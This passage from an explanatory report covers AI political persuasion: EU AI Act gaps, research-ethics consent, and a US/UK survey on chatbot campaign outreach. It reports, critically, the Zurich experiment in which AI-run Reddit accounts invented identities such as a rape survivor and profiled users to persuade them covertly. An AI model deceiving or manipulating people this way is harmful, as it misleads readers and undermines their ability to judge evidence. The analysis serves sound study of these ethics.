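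If the car ban went to a referendum, an autocomplete tool slanted for the campaign would probably count as high-risk, but so would a chatbot that openly argued for the campaign's side. General-purpose chatbots with adequate safeguards don't count as high-risk, and neither do ordinary recommendation systems, even though the Commission accepts that these can influence political opinions. The election rules therefore depend on intent, and an accidental bias could reach far more voters than a campaign's chatbot without counting as high-risk.

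Other EU laws fill some of the gaps. Consumer law bans misleading and aggressive sales practices even when they cause no significant harm, but it protects the decisions people make as customers, not as voters. The rules on targeted political advertising online require explicit consent to the use of personal data, but someone can give that consent without knowing which opinion an advertiser hopes to change.

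### Research without consent

Researchers who study covert persuasion face the same problem, because telling participants everything would spoil the experiment. Participants usually agree to take part without knowing the full purpose, an ethics committee reviews what the researchers plan to hold back, and the researchers explain it afterwards. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, for example, participants agreed that they might see persuasive information, but did not agree to a particular topic or direction.

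Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts on r/changemyview without asking its users for consent. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another AI model first guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules didn't allow undisclosed AI comments. Users found out in April 2025, when the moderators told them.

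The researchers argued that society needs to know how well AI persuades people in a realistic setting, and that asking for consent first would have made it unrealistic. They said they had checked each comment before it went up. An ethics committee at the university had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results. Their draft had reported that the AI's comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments.

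Unlike most targets of covert persuasion, these people had asked someone to change their minds. That is a kind of consent, but only to arguments from other forum members, who were supposed to be human. A survivor's account of an assault is evidence as well as argument, and readers give it weight because they believe it happened. Inventing the survivor left readers unable to judge that evidence, however sound the rest of the comment was.

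The forum also made tracing easier than usual, because users there award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their view. The deltas left a public record of what had persuaded them. Readers who changed their minds without awarding a delta had no such record, and may never have heard about the experiment.

Debriefing participants after a study is a weaker remedy here than in most research, because it doesn't reliably reverse a change in their opinions. Participants who object can usually have their data deleted, but that doesn't restore their old opinion. Researchers therefore have reason to choose topics on which a leftover shift would do little damage, and to test whether their debriefing works before they rely on it.

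The AI Act leaves much of this to research ethics. It exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and the European Commission mentions studies of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli as an example. Researchers are still expected to follow recognised ethical standards. A separate exemption for pre-release product testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, for which the Act's special rules require participants' informed consent.

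### What people find acceptable

Surveys can show what kinds of influence people would object to if they knew about them, though they can't settle what counts as valid consent. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to contact people like them. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact would come from a human or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

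The table shows how much each feature changed the average answer on a seven-point scale.

| | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | Chatbot instead of human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) |

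People objected to persuasion mainly because they saw it as a threat to their freedom to hold their own opinion. They seem to have objected to the chatbot for a different reason. The chatbot raised the sense of threat only slightly, but it lowered acceptability by about 0.4 SD in both countries, and people were more likely to say that campaigns shouldn't operate this way. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch interpret this as a judgement about who or what should talk to voters.

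The researchers expected people to react especially strongly to a chatbot that set out to persuade. It got the worst ratings overall, but the objections to chatbots and to persuasion didn't reinforce each other. In Britain, using a chatbot did less additional damage on several measures when the campaign already meant to persuade. A campaign that only wants to inform people therefore can't assume they will mind its chatbot less.

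People were reacting to a short description of a campaign that always disagreed with them on issues they cared about deeply. The description fully disclosed the chatbot and its purpose. Nobody rated a campaign that hid either one, though it would be surprising if people liked that better.

People disapproved of the chatbot but were about as willing to talk to it as to a human. The confidence intervals rule out a drop in willingness of more than about 0.2 points in either country, though willingness was already low and may have had little room to fall. A campaign that counted only how many voters replied would miss their disapproval.
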